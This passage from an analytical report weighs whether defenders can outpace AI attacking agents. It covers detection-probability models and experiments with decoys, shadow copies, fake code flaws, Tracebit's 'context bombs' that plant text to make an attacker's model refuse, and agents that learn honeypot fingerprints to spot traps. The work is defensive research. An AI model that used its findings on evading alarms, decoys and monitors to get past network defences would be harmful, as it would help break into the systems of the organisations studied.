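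A median of 15 hours would give an alert security team plenty of time to intervene. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC found in March that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But noise helps only defenders with the tools and staff to detect it, and when AISI ran agents against a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity.

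### Whether overstretched defenders can use decoys

Murphy and Stone's argument suggests a reason to doubt that deception will change much. The same few people who are behind on patching would have to deploy the decoys, keep them convincing and respond to their alarms. An organisation that has lost track of its own servers, as Equifax had, will struggle to place believable fakes among them. Decoys also take time away from repairs, and Digital Watch reports that the NCSC advises most organisations to put patching known flaws and controlling access ahead of worrying about zero days.

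This objection is strong against an elaborate honeypot but weaker against a canary credential. Planting a false key takes little effort, and no business function depends on the key, so it avoids Chismon's worry about breaking live services. But somebody still has to act on the alert. Grafana Labs contained its intruder within minutes because staff were there to respond, whereas a small firm might not read a weekend alert until Monday. The firm could pay a monitoring company to watch for alerts, or use a trap such as Mantis's tarpit, which works without a human response but still needs somebody to install and maintain it.

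Mittelsteadt and colleagues are concerned about speed and scale, but they still recommend building honeypots for AI agents. They assign the work to governments, philanthropists and organisations that already run honeypots, so overstretched defenders would not have to do it. But a honeypot run by somebody else is mainly useful for learning how attacking agents behave, and does not divert an agent that is already inside a particular company's network.

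## The case that defenders can gain the advantage

Defenders own the system, so they can read its source code, repair flaws before anyone attacks, choose what an intruder will find inside and watch what the intruder does there. Few organisations have had the staff to do all this well, but the case for defenders is that AI agents can now do much of the work.

### Reading the code first

*A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, suggests that defenders use AI to check their own code for vulnerabilities before deploying it. If a developer fixes a flaw that early, customers don't have to install an update and attackers can't exploit the flaw.

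In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, if there are ten flaws and each side spends two units of effort, the attacker's expected number of zero days is 1.6. Suppose that having the source code lets the defender find five flaws (an invented figure) per unit of effort instead of one. The defender then finds all ten, and the attacker gets none. If each side spends one unit, the defender's higher rate reduces the attacker's expected zero days from 0.9 to 0.5.

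Access to source code gives defenders an advantage only if attackers don't have it too. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports official guidance that predicts heavy use of AI to find flaws in open-source software, because anyone can read the code. Most organisations also run a lot of software that they did not write and cannot change. The supplier has the advantage of owning the code, while the customer has to wait for a fix and install it.

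Even if defenders find most of the flaws, attackers can turn to other methods, such as buying a password from an employee. The RUSI commentary argues that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills or insider threats.

The owner's control over the network doesn't depend on source code. The owner can plant decoys or move a suspected attacker to a shadow copy, which is an isolated clone of a real service. The owner can also record what happens at each stage of an attack, which matters because most attacks have many stages.

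### Ten chances to catch an intruder

Small chances of detection add up over the steps of an attack, as in the earlier example of a 32-step intrusion, so a small improvement at each step makes a large difference. If an attack takes ten steps and the defender has a 10% chance of catching the intruder at each, the intruder goes unnoticed with probability $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$. Raising the chance of detection to 20% per step lowers this to $0.8^{10}\approx 0.11$.

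The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that escaping notice at one step does not change the odds at the next, which is often false. Suppose half of all intruders use a method the alarms cannot detect, and the other half face a 20% chance of detection at each step. The average chance of detection is still 10% per step, but about 55% of intruders, rather than 35%, complete all ten steps unnoticed. The AISI test in which a commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity is an extreme case. More alarms of the same kind would probably have missed the agents too.

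Dependence between the steps of an attack can also help the defender. An analyst may ignore one strange login, but will take the next strange event on that machine more seriously.

The number of steps can also vary. If each step carries a 20% chance of detection, an intruder who finds a five-step route has a 33% chance of going unnoticed, which cancels nearly all the benefit of better detection. The misconfigured router in Zero Energy gave AISI's agents this kind of shortcut.

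### Many attackers, and attackers that learn

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks how well layers of defence would work if AI could launch as many attacks as a computer worm does but make each one different.

In the simplest version of Lohn's model, an attack has to get past $n$ defences, each of which fails with probability $p$. If there are $N$ independent attacks, the chance that at least one gets through is

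$$L = 1-(1-p^n)^N.$$

Ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach from five attacks to about one in a thousand. If the number of attacks grows a millionfold, 17 more defences of the same quality keep the chance that low. The protection multiplies because each new defence stops the same share of the attacks that reach it. Seventeen more defences would still be a lot for a small company, and Lohn acknowledges that extra defences can add expense and hinder people's work.

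Another version treats each defence as a delay. If an attacker needs time $\tau$ to get past each of $n$ defences, and the defender discovers intruders at rate $\lambda$, a single attack succeeds with probability $e^{-\lambda\tau n}$. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, $\lambda\tau$ and this probability stay the same, although the attacker has time for more attempts. With ten defences and $\lambda\tau=0.5$, an attack succeeds 0.7% of the time. If only the attacker becomes ten times faster, this rises to 61%.

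Lohn doubts that AI will speed up every part of an attack this much. Hard drives encrypt at the same speed whether a person or an AI gives the command, and attackers often go slowly to avoid setting off alarms. The system's owner can also slow an intruder down by limiting the speed of file transfers, locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

An attacker that learns from failure is more dangerous. In Lohn's most extreme case, each defence stops the attacker once and never again, so 20 defences last for only 40 attempts. The defender's main hope is to detect those attempts. Lohn gives an example with 15 defences, where each attempt on a defence has a 5% chance of breaking it for good. The defender detects 5% of attempts and removes the attacker. On average, an attacker fails 285 times before getting past all 15 defences. Lohn calculates that even with 100,000 separate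 attackers, the chance that any of them gets through is below 5%.

That figure is far too low, because the calculation gives every attacker the average number of failures. Some attackers get lucky and need far fewer, and among 100,000 attackers the lucky ones matter most. If $u$ is the chance that a failed attempt goes undetected, the chance of getting past all the defences unseen is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-(1-p)u}\right)^n=\left(\frac{0.05}{1-0.95\times 0.95}\right)^{15}\approx 0.000045.$$

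Each attacker's chance of getting through is about one in 22,000, so with 100,000 attackers a breach is about 99% likely. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. Seven more defences bring the chance of a breach back below 5%, and doubling the detection rate to 10% brings it down to about 1%. But if the defender detects only 1% of attempts, about 7% of attackers get through, which means thousands of breaches.

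The model also assumes that attackers do not share what they learn, in case defenders are listening, and that after each detection the defender repairs everything the attacker broke. The first assumption is reasonable for rival criminal groups, but much less so for a thousand copies of one agent working for the same group.

### Agents that attack and defend at the same time

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested attack and defence together in 23 matches on Hack The Box. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's. The platform awarded points for capturing files and keeping services running. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

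The contest gave defenders part of the owner's advantage. The defending agent had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent started with only a network address.

| Result | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defending agent found a flaw | 28 | 60.9% |
| Defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
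| Patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Patched a flaw, kept services fully available and had no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

Patching was significantly more common than breaking in, but the difference disappeared once defenders also had to keep their services running. Defending agents often interrupted their own services by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. Chismon worries about this kind of mistake. Only three of the 11 matches with a winner were won by capturing files.

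Some repairs were careful. In one match, a defending agent found a service that ran a program in debugging mode, which could have let an intruder run commands on the machine. The agent backed up the script, removed the debugging option and restarted the service. Its team kept full marks for availability, and the opponent never got in.

Balassone and colleagues describe the result as near-parity and a challenge to claims that AI favours attackers. The sample is too small to establish parity. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the attackers' success rate and the defenders' success rate under the strictest standard runs from about 4 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 30 in the attackers'. However, that standard understates the defenders' performance. Nobody broke into 33 of the 46 machines, but most of those do not count as successes under the standard because the defending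 agent had patched nothing or had interrupted a service.

The matches were also short, which probably hurt attackers more because a full attack takes several stages. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and later models are much more capable, though attack and defence may not have improved equally. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches are affiliated with Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software used in the contest, and in their paper they urge defenders to adopt it.

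The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, has demonstrated automated patching. Few tests yet require agents to repair a system under attack while keeping it running.

### Layers that watch different things

In a May 2026 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt and colleagues draw on Lohn's work to argue that governments and companies should prioritise detection. Their approach, which they call "detection-in-depth", combines several kinds of detection because, they argue, no single kind will catch agents reliably.

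The first layer would check agents as they enter a system. Agents that deal with critical infrastructure, such as power networks, would carry a digital identifier that is hard to forge. Attackers have no reason to identify their agents honestly, but traffic without an identifier would then stand out.

Another layer would operate inside the network, where AI would sort alerts and honeypots would be designed to detect attacking agents. Honeypots have an advantage over alarms that look for known malicious code, because any visitor to a honeypot is suspicious, whatever tools it uses. The AI that sorts alerts is more exposed, because an intruder could plant injections in the alerts, as Heckel warned.

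In the last layer, organisations would share information with each other. An attacker can split an attack into harmless-looking tasks and give them to different AI models, so that no one company sees the whole attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models used together succeeded in producing malicious code 43% of the time, compared with 3% for either model alone. They propose an international exchange where model developers, cloud companies and others could pool what they see.

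Such layers come closer to the independence that the ten-step calculation requires, because a trick that hides an agent from one may not hide it from another. But the calculation also requires a decent chance of detection at each step, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to lower that chance. Google has already found malware that uses a language model to rewrite its code every hour, which makes it hard to recognise from earlier copies. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also say that almost nothing is known about how attacking agents behave, so nobody can yet tell how much the layers would improve detection.

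### Horne's argument

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made a broader case for defenders in a speech on 22 April 2026 at CYBERUK, the government's annual security conference (ADS Advance, *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously*, 2026). According to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a net positive for UK cyber security*, he argued that tools such as Mythos Preview could be a net benefit to defence if they have proper safeguards, because they quickly expose organisations that have neglected the basics and so give defenders a chance to get ahead of criminals.

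Horne told Sky News the same day that the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities" (Manthorpe, 2026, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*). If he is right, familiar measures such as monitoring systems and patching promptly should still work, as long as organisations carry them out much faster. Horne wanted them to act with "10 times urgency".

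His optimism is conditional. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* summarises an article in which he says the long-term effect could be positive if suppliers use AI to find and fix weaknesses throughout the life of their products. He also warns of immediate risks. These qualifications make his view easier to reconcile with that of his colleague Chismon, who was writing about what defenders can safely automate today.

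AISI and the NCSC, which both advise the British government on these questions, are working together on using AI to strengthen systems, investigate threats and automate some of the response. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces this work and gives its aim as helping to "retain a defender advantage", which assumes that defenders already have one.

In November, Martin reported Horne's warning that an "unprecedented rise" in incidents was a real prospect, because attackers could now exploit flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long. Horne also said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Both could be true in the early period of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, when more searching helps the attacker. The later shift towards defence requires suppliers to remove flaws faster than new code adds them. The record number of fixes does not show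 whether they are doing so, because it could mean either that few flaws remain or that there were far more than anyone thought.

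## Do decoys protect the real target?

Suppose an attacking agent finds a fake administrator's page and spends an hour on it. If the agent then gives up, the decoy has prevented a break-in. If it uses a working exploit on the fake page, the decoy has diverted the attack. If it moves on and breaks into the real page, the decoy has only delayed it. If somebody sees an alarm during that hour, the decoy has revealed the intruder. Researchers count all of these effects as evidence that deception works, but delay and detection protect the real page only if somebody uses the time or responds to the alarm.

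How effective a decoy appears also depends on the baseline. Most experiments compare decoys with no defence. An owner could instead spend the same effort on fixing weaknesses or cutting off suspicious visitors, and a decoy that is better than no defence might add nothing to those measures.

### Decoys next to an open way in

Most decoys leave the real weakness in place and rely on the agent going after the bait instead. Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, built a web application with a real database flaw at one address and a fake weak point at another. Ordinary users have no reason to visit the fake address, but an agent exploring the site can find it. A language model writes the replies there, and the fake flaw looks more promising the longer the agent persists.

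Eight publicly available attacking agents, each running on two models, made three attempts per model. Without a defence, they exploited the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs (95.8%). With AgentTrap, they still exploited it in 38 (79.2%). A decoy that always gave the same reply left 44 successes, and one that escalated after a fixed number of visits left 43. (AgentTrap also tries to trick the agent into handing over its own API key, which worked in nearly a fifth of runs.)

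AgentTrap's small effect was mostly on a few weak attackers. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for five of the eight successes lost with AgentTrap in place. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 17 of 18 runs without it and 16 of 18 with it. The real flaw was evidently easy to find and exploit, so a capable agent could look at the bait and still have plenty of time to exploit the flaw.

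Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, also left the real path open but got a much stronger result. They used 15 applications from CVE-Bench, a benchmark of web applications with real, published flaws. An automatic grader checks whether the attacker has done actual damage, such as reading a secret file or running code. The attacker was again PentestGPT, in a recent version running on four newer models, with 200 tool calls per attempt.

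AgentSnare advertises a maintenance login in places that attackers routinely check, such as comments in a page's code. The login leads to a fake computer, where most files are created only when the agent asks for them. When the agent opens a settings file, a small language model generates one that suits what the agent has been looking for, perhaps with a password for an internal database. Ordinary software then records the invented facts and rejects any later invention that contradicts them. If the agent tries the database fifty steps later, it finds it at the location given in the file.

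The table shows, for each model, how many of 15 applications the agent exploited in at least one of three attempts. Cowrie and HoneyLLMd are both honeypots. Cowrie gives scripted replies, while HoneyLLMd uses a language model to adapt its replies.

| Attacking model | No defence | Fixed decoys | Cowrie | HoneyLLMd | AgentSnare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
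| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| All (of 60) | 29 | 29 | 19 | 13 | 0 |

None of the 13 fixed decoys prevented an attack. They were of the kinds used in Mantis and *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, where ten such decoys had kept PentestGPT out of every defended machine. Six had nothing to do with the flaw the newer agents were pursuing, so the agents ignored them. The agents dropped another five after one or two checks, and the last two failed because the agent already had a working attack. The targets differed from those in the earlier experiment, and Wang and colleagues had an interest in showing that fixed decoys fail. Even so, a decoy that stopped an agent in 2024 may not stop one now.

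Without a defence, the agents succeeded in only 29 of the 60 cases, and AgentSnare stopped them in all 29. The agents spent 49.9% of their tool calls in the decoy, so they still had about 100 calls per attempt for everything else. Losing half their calls seems unlikely to explain why Opus 4.6 failed on all 13 applications that it could otherwise break, though the experiment included no undefended runs with 100 calls to test this. The decoy also supplied false evidence of success. Agents claimed to have completed the task 724 times, about four times per run, and based 648 of those claims on material from the decoy. An agent that appears to have the secret already has less reason to look for another way in. A criminal might later discover that the stolen data was worthless and send the agent back, but the test didn't include an operator who could do this.

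A separate test suggests that consistency between replies matters more than the quality of each one. With no defence in place, the attacker, running on MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, exploited six of 15 applications. It still exploited four when GPT-6 Luna, a much stronger model than AgentSnare's own, improvised the fake computer's reply to each command. Adding AgentSnare's record-keeping software reduced this to one. With the same software and AgentSnare's own small model, the attacker exploited three applications before the model was specially trained and none afterwards. These differences are small on 15 applications, but they fit the failures of the fixed decoys, which offered the agent no believable next step. AgentSnare also worked in a short test against an agent that was looking for decoys.

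### Moving the attacker to a copy

A defender can avoid relying on the agent's preferences by making the real target inaccessible. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step way to do this.

Before any attack, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 plans the decoys. It reads the application's source code, probes a test copy and lists up to ten places where an attacker is likely to strike. It does not know which published flaw the application contains.

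Another Opus 4.8 agent turns the list into lures, including decoy pages, hints that lead to them and false credentials. Automated checks reject any decoy page whose address the real application already uses, so ordinary visitors should not run into one.

Next, a router confirms which visitors are attackers. The router is fixed code with no language model in it, and it sits between visitors and the application. If a visitor sends something that looks like attack code, or asks for five missing pages within twenty requests, the router marks the visitor as a suspect but still lets it reach the real application. The router confirms the visitor as an attacker when the visitor opens a decoy, uses a false credential or sends attack code to a place on the list.

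The router sends the confirming request and everything after it from that visitor to a shadow copy, which has the same flaws as the real application but holds a fake secret. The router never moves the visitor back to the real application.

Roh and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of moving an attacker to a copy dates back to at least 2005. Their design adds lures planned from the source code, and it can protect against a flaw that nobody has found yet.

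They tested the design against Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source attack tool that criminals had used in real intrusions. ARTEX coordinates several agents, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in this test. The table shows how many real applications each attacker compromised, and how often an exploit worked only on the copy.

| Attacker | Applications | No defence | With the plan | Exploit worked only on the copy |
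|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 from CVE-Bench | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) | 14 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The Opus 4.8 result was partly measured on the 40 applications that Roh and colleagues used to develop the deception, and the agent that designed the lures had notes on how this attacker behaved. The 20 new applications are a better test because nobody had tuned the defence on them. ARTEX's result on the original 40 is also sound despite the missing runs. Most of those runs are missing because ARTEX used a web tool that the rules forbade, and none of them compromised the real target either.

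In about half of its valid runs against the plan, ARTEX developed a working exploit, but on the copy. The defence therefore diverted attacks far more than it defeated them, and its success depended on the router acting before a working exploit reached the real application. The router usually acted quickly, confirming ARTEX after a median of six requests and 27 seconds on the CVE-Bench applications.

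The defence sometimes worked only narrowly. The planning agent's list included the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans. When the list missed it, the router had to catch ARTEX doing something else first. In one run, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to an address that didn't exist before it opened a decoy. An agent that went straight to the flaw could have got through. Opus 4.8 compromised five applications, in one case because it received the real secret before the router had confirmed it. A version of the defence with stricter rules and lures that adapted during the attack reduced the five to one, but the difference could be due to chance.

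A simpler defence might have worked as well. Once the router has confirmed an attacker, it could refuse all further requests, which should also keep the exploit away from the real application without the expense of running a second copy. Roh and colleagues did not test this, and they say their results do not show that diverting attackers is better than blocking them.

The main argument for diverting is that a blocked attacker knows it has been caught and can return from another address, whereas a diverted one may carry on without noticing. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs across both versions of the defence, which is some evidence that it didn't notice the diversion. Opus 4.8 never reported one as genuine in 80 runs. But each attacker had a single connection that the router could always recognise, so the experiment couldn't test whether diverted attackers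 return less often than blocked ones. On the open internet, an attacker that changed its address would start again as an unknown visitor.

Diverting a legitimate user also does more harm than showing them an error message. If the router wrongly confirmed a customer as an attacker, it would send them to a fake application, where they might enter real orders. In 117 runs, the router never made this mistake with a program that imitated ordinary browsing, but that program only followed links and did not log in, search or upload anything. Planning cost about $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application, so most of the expense comes from keeping a convincing copy running and releasing honest users who end up in it.

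### Closing the weakness instead

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) compared deception with ordinary repair, which most studies of decoys do not do. The target was a mock service that held records. Its weakness was a debugging page that revealed the real key needed to export them.

In a preliminary trial, Ghifiardi left this page in place and put decoys elsewhere on the service, including a backup file containing a canary credential. An agent running on a 9.7-billion-parameter model ignored the decoys, read the real key and exported the records in six requests. It did the same when the decoys adapted to its behaviour. There was only one run of each kind, but the result is easy to explain because the agent already had what it needed and had no reason to explore.

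The main experiment used Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, in 60 sessions:

| Debugging page | Sessions with real records stolen | Sessions in which the service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Replaced with a canary credential | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the page was enough to prevent the thefts, and the canary credential added no measurable protection. Had Ghifiardi left out the sessions with the page removed, deception would have seemed to prevent all 20 thefts. But removing the page left no thefts for deception to prevent, so the experiment cannot show whether a decoy would help when a weakness remains. The result applies to weaknesses that the owner has found and can fix. Mantis and the Gingerbread House design are meant for weaknesses the owner has not found, so their results do not conflict with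 this one.

The credential did help the service detect the agent. With the page removed, the agent got an error, and the service got no information about who had asked. With the credential in place, the service identified the agent and cut it off in 19 of 20 sessions. In the other session, the agent read the bait but then tried a key that the service did not recognise. Ghifiardi also connected a real honeypot to the service on Google's cloud. The service was refusing the attacker's requests within about a third of a second of the attacker logging in to the honeypot, even though the attacker held a valid key. Another client completed all 100 of its requests.

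Both models were much smaller than the Claude and GPT models in the other experiments, and the instructions listed the pages for the 4-billion-parameter agent to look at. A stronger agent might have found another way in or distrusted the key. Even for this agent, no thefts in 20 sessions is compatible with a true theft rate as high as 16%.

In a later exercise, several attacking agents shared the service with one legitimate agent, also running on the 4-billion-parameter model. The legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it visited the debugging page anyway and used the key it found there instead, so the service cut it off. An alarm from a canary credential is therefore weaker evidence of an attack where legitimate AI agents are also working, since one of them may use the credential because it looks useful. In another exercise, a legitimate agent running on the 9.7-billion-parameter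 model saw the bait and left it alone. Two exercises cannot show how common the problem is, but a company that lets its own agents search its files should expect some false alarms. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute ban in these experiments.

### Fake flaws in published code

An owner who publishes source code can plant decoys in it that can waste an attacker's effort before any break-in begins. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 300 searches for flaws by an agent running on Qwen3.8-Flash. Checking a suspected flaw took the agent about 11 times as much effort as suspecting it. In an average search, the agent suspected 32 flaws and began to check 24, but it abandoned most of its checks.

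Their system, RedHerring, adds code that looks dangerous but can never run. Each fake flaw copies the structure of a real, published flaw, but the dangerous line sits behind a condition that no input can satisfy.

The agent must find it hard to tell that the condition is impossible, while the owner must be certain of it. One version relies on remainders. No square number leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 21, so a program that waits for such a number waits forever. Anyone can confirm this by trying every remainder from 0 to 20. RedHerring uses the same idea with much larger numbers. It multiplies two large secret primes to get $N$ and picks a number $A$ for which

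$$x^2 \equiv A \pmod{N}$$

has no solution. The owner can check this quickly with the secret primes. The agent sees only $N$ and $A$, and cryptographers believe that deciding whether a solution exists is then impractically hard. The agent can still decide to skip every suspicious path with a condition like this in front of it, but it will then miss any real flaw behind similar code.

Across 33 open-source projects and five models, agents searching code that RedHerring had seeded with fake flaws found 39% to 60% fewer real flaws than agents with the same budget and no fakes. They spent 31% to 52% of the text they generated on the fakes. The main effect is delay, because an agent that wastes half its effort needs about twice the budget to do the same amount of useful work, and perhaps less than that once it has run out of fakes to check. Doubling the budget is a real obstacle for somebody searching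 thousands of projects, but a minor one for somebody who wants a flaw in one particular program.

Decoys would also waste the effort of honest researchers, who use similar agents on the same published code to find and report flaws, unless the owner told them which ones to ignore. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this would slow both sides' searches. The defender would gain only if the decoys slowed attackers more than researchers.

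### Making attacks slow and expensive

The largest test of delay comes from Tracebit, which sells decoys. Its first "context bombs" were the short planted texts described earlier, which make the attacker's model refuse to continue. Tracebit's *Context bombs* reports that, across five models and 152 runs, one such text cut complete takeovers of a cloud account from 36% of runs to 1%. Schneier's objection about models without guardrails applies to this method.

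In October 2026, Tracebit tested nine techniques, most of which do not depend on refusal, and applied the same name to them. *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) covers 773 runs on seven models, about ten for each model under each condition. The agent began with limited access to a simulated company's Amazon cloud account and had two hours to steal protected data, run code or gain more privileges. Tracebit defined nine such objectives. One trap makes the agent crack several layers of encryption, and another is a slow password-recovery service. The baseline already contained canary credentials and similar tripwires, so the comparison measures what the new traps add to ordinary decoys.

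Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 baseline runs and in 13 of 70 runs with all nine traps in place. The traps stopped most attacks, at least within two hours, but their effect varied widely by model. With the traps in place, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached no objectives in 40 runs combined. GLM-5.3 succeeded in two of ten runs, Claude Opus in three of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in eight of ten.

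For Astra, then, the traps mostly added time and expense. Its average run grew from 9 minutes to 81, and the average cost of running the model rose from $5.55 to $21.77. The average number of objectives per run fell from 2.4 to 1.1. Dividing cost by objectives gives, in dollars,

$$\frac{5.55}{2.4}\approx 2.30 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{21.77}{1.1}\approx 19.80.$$

For Astra, each objective became eight to nine times as expensive. Tracebit's headline figure is a 23-fold increase across six models, from $1.33 to $31.10 per objective. That average includes models that spent money and achieved almost nothing, which sharply raises the cost per objective. Astra's figure is a better guide to how the traps affect an attacker that can still succeed.

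Twenty dollars is very little to pay for a company's protected data, so the expense alone would deter hardly anyone who had chosen a valuable target. It matters more to an attacker who tries thousands of targets and expects most to yield nothing. Tracebit similarly argues that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run many attempts at once, so decoys are useful mainly for stopping them from reaching their goal.

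Individual traps had different effects. The layered encryption alone slowed GLM-5.3 from an average of 4 minutes to 31, but the model still reached an objective in all ten runs, as it had without the encryption. A fake security report listed resources that were really vulnerable and described them as decoys. With this report alone, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek together reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, although the real weaknesses were still there.

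In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, Astra reached its objectives sooner with the fake report than without it, probably because the report lists the network's weakest points. An agent will avoid those points if it believes the report, but if it checks, it learns where to attack. A defender who plants such a report is relying on the attacker's model to believe it, but does not choose that model and usually cannot identify it.

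Some of the measured effect may not carry over to other networks, because Tracebit develops its traps in the same simulated environment in which it tests them. According to its account of the test environment, if a prototype does not change the attacker's score, the engineer adjusts it or discards it. The remaining traps are therefore partly fitted to that environment and to the models Tracebit had available. The testing is otherwise more careful than one might expect from a vendor. Tracebit runs a matching control for each model, starts every run in a fresh environment and does not count refusals as successes for the defence.

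Delaying an attacker also costs the defender money, though the amount depends on the decoy. Tracebit's traps need no language model once they are in place, so the defender pays almost nothing while the attacker pays for every step. Honeypots that generate their replies have a running cost. *Honeyval* (2026) tested honeypots run by language models against attacking agents and found that, in most pairings, the honeypot cost less to run than the agent. These honeypots also held most agents for longer than a honeypot with fixed rules did. AgentSnare's small model runs on one graphics card, while renting a large commercial model for the same work would cost up to $3.61 per attack. Running costs therefore seem unlikely to prevent defenders from using even elaborate decoys, though staff time still might.

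### The time between alarm and damage

In November, Tracebit repeated the experiment with a modified copy of ARTEX as the harness. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without traps or canaries, and in 11 of 59 with all nine traps. The overall results were similar to October's, but results for individual models differed.

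| Attacking model | Successful runs with traps, October (about 10 each) | Successful runs with traps, ARTEX copy | Median time to first canary, ARTEX copy | Median time to first objective, successful ARTEX runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 0 of 10 | 12 min 36 s | None |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 5 of 9 | 2 min 43 s | 48 min 18 s |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 0 | 1 of 10 | 1 min 31 s | 12 min 22 s |
| Kimi | 0 | 1 of 10 | 3 min 54 s | 34 min 4 s |
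| Qwen | 0 | 2 of 10 | 4 min 6 s | 39 min 13 s |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 2 of 10 | 1 min 46 s | 19 min 10 s |

Astra went from the most successful attacker to the least, while GLM-5.3 improved. With about ten runs per model, some of this could be luck, but luck alone would hardly explain a drop from eight successes to none. The harness evidently affects how an agent handles deception, perhaps as much as the model does. A decoy's success rate against "Astra" or "Claude" is therefore a rate against one combination of model, harness and instructions.

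Detection was much more consistent. Agents touched a canary in all 59 runs, and for five of the six models the median time to the first touch was under five minutes. In runs where GLM-5.3 reached an objective, the alarm typically came about 45 minutes before the first one. A security team on duty could do a lot in that time, but much less in the 11 minutes it would have had in GPT-5.6 Cyber's one successful run.

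Nobody used that time in either of Tracebit's experiments. Each run continued, whatever alarms the agent set off, until the agent had compromised the environment, given up or run out of time. Agents could therefore succeed in 70 of 71 baseline runs in October on a network with many tripwires. Ghifiardi's service automatically cut the agent off when it triggered the alarm, but the attacker was very weak and the service had no other weakness for it to exploit. None of these experiments tested the arrangement that seems most promising, which combines traps that slow down a strong agent with an alarm that removes it.

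## How long does deception work once attackers expect it?

Most agents in experiments so far had no special preparation for traps. Attackers can change that quickly, because once somebody has worked out how to recognise a trap, they can put the explanation in the prompt given to every copy of the agent.

No published study appears to have followed one trap for months to see when it stops working. Researchers have instead varied what the attacker knows. This is a reasonable substitute, because an attacker would spend most of that time learning about the trap.

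### Honeypots that attackers already know

A honeypot imitates other software, and most imitations contain mistakes. Researchers have published many fingerprints, or details of behaviour that give a honeypot away, for the popular free honeypots. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide survey that recognised 7,605 honeypots with a single packet each. The owners of 27% of them had not updated the software in the previous 31 months, so a published fingerprint can stay useful for years.

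Their own experiment tested what an AI agent does with this knowledge. Their system, Rouxii, gives a language model a fixed set of probes. The model chooses which to run, reads the results and decides whether each service is real or a honeypot. One version received only the raw results, while the other also received a prompt explaining which details were known fingerprints and how to interpret them. Both versions used the same models, probes and targets.

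The honeypots were Cowrie, which imitates a remote login service; Conpot, which imitates industrial controllers; and GasPot, the fake fuel gauge. Cordeiro and colleagues combined them in eleven ways, some of which also included a real login service, and collected 1,544 reports. The table shows how many honeypots each model identified correctly.

| Model | Raw results only | With known fingerprints |
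|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 48 of 336 (14%) | 336 of 336 (100%) |
| Qwen 3.6 (27B) | 53 of 336 (16%) | 336 of 336 (100%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 88 of 336 (26%) | 307 of 336 (91%) |
| All | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |

An agent that called everything a honeypot would also score 100%, so false alarms matter just as much. With the fingerprints, the agent mistook the real login service for a honeypot in 1 of 142 cases (0.7%), compared with 7 of 142 without them. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by contrast, general instructions to avoid traps made one agent reject 94% of harmless items. Knowing exactly what to look for apparently lets an agent spot honeypots without suspecting everything. But the test included only one kind of real service. Cordeiro and colleagues had no real industrial equipment, so they could not measure false alarms for the industrial honeypots, where the prompt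 made the biggest difference (from 11% to 97%).

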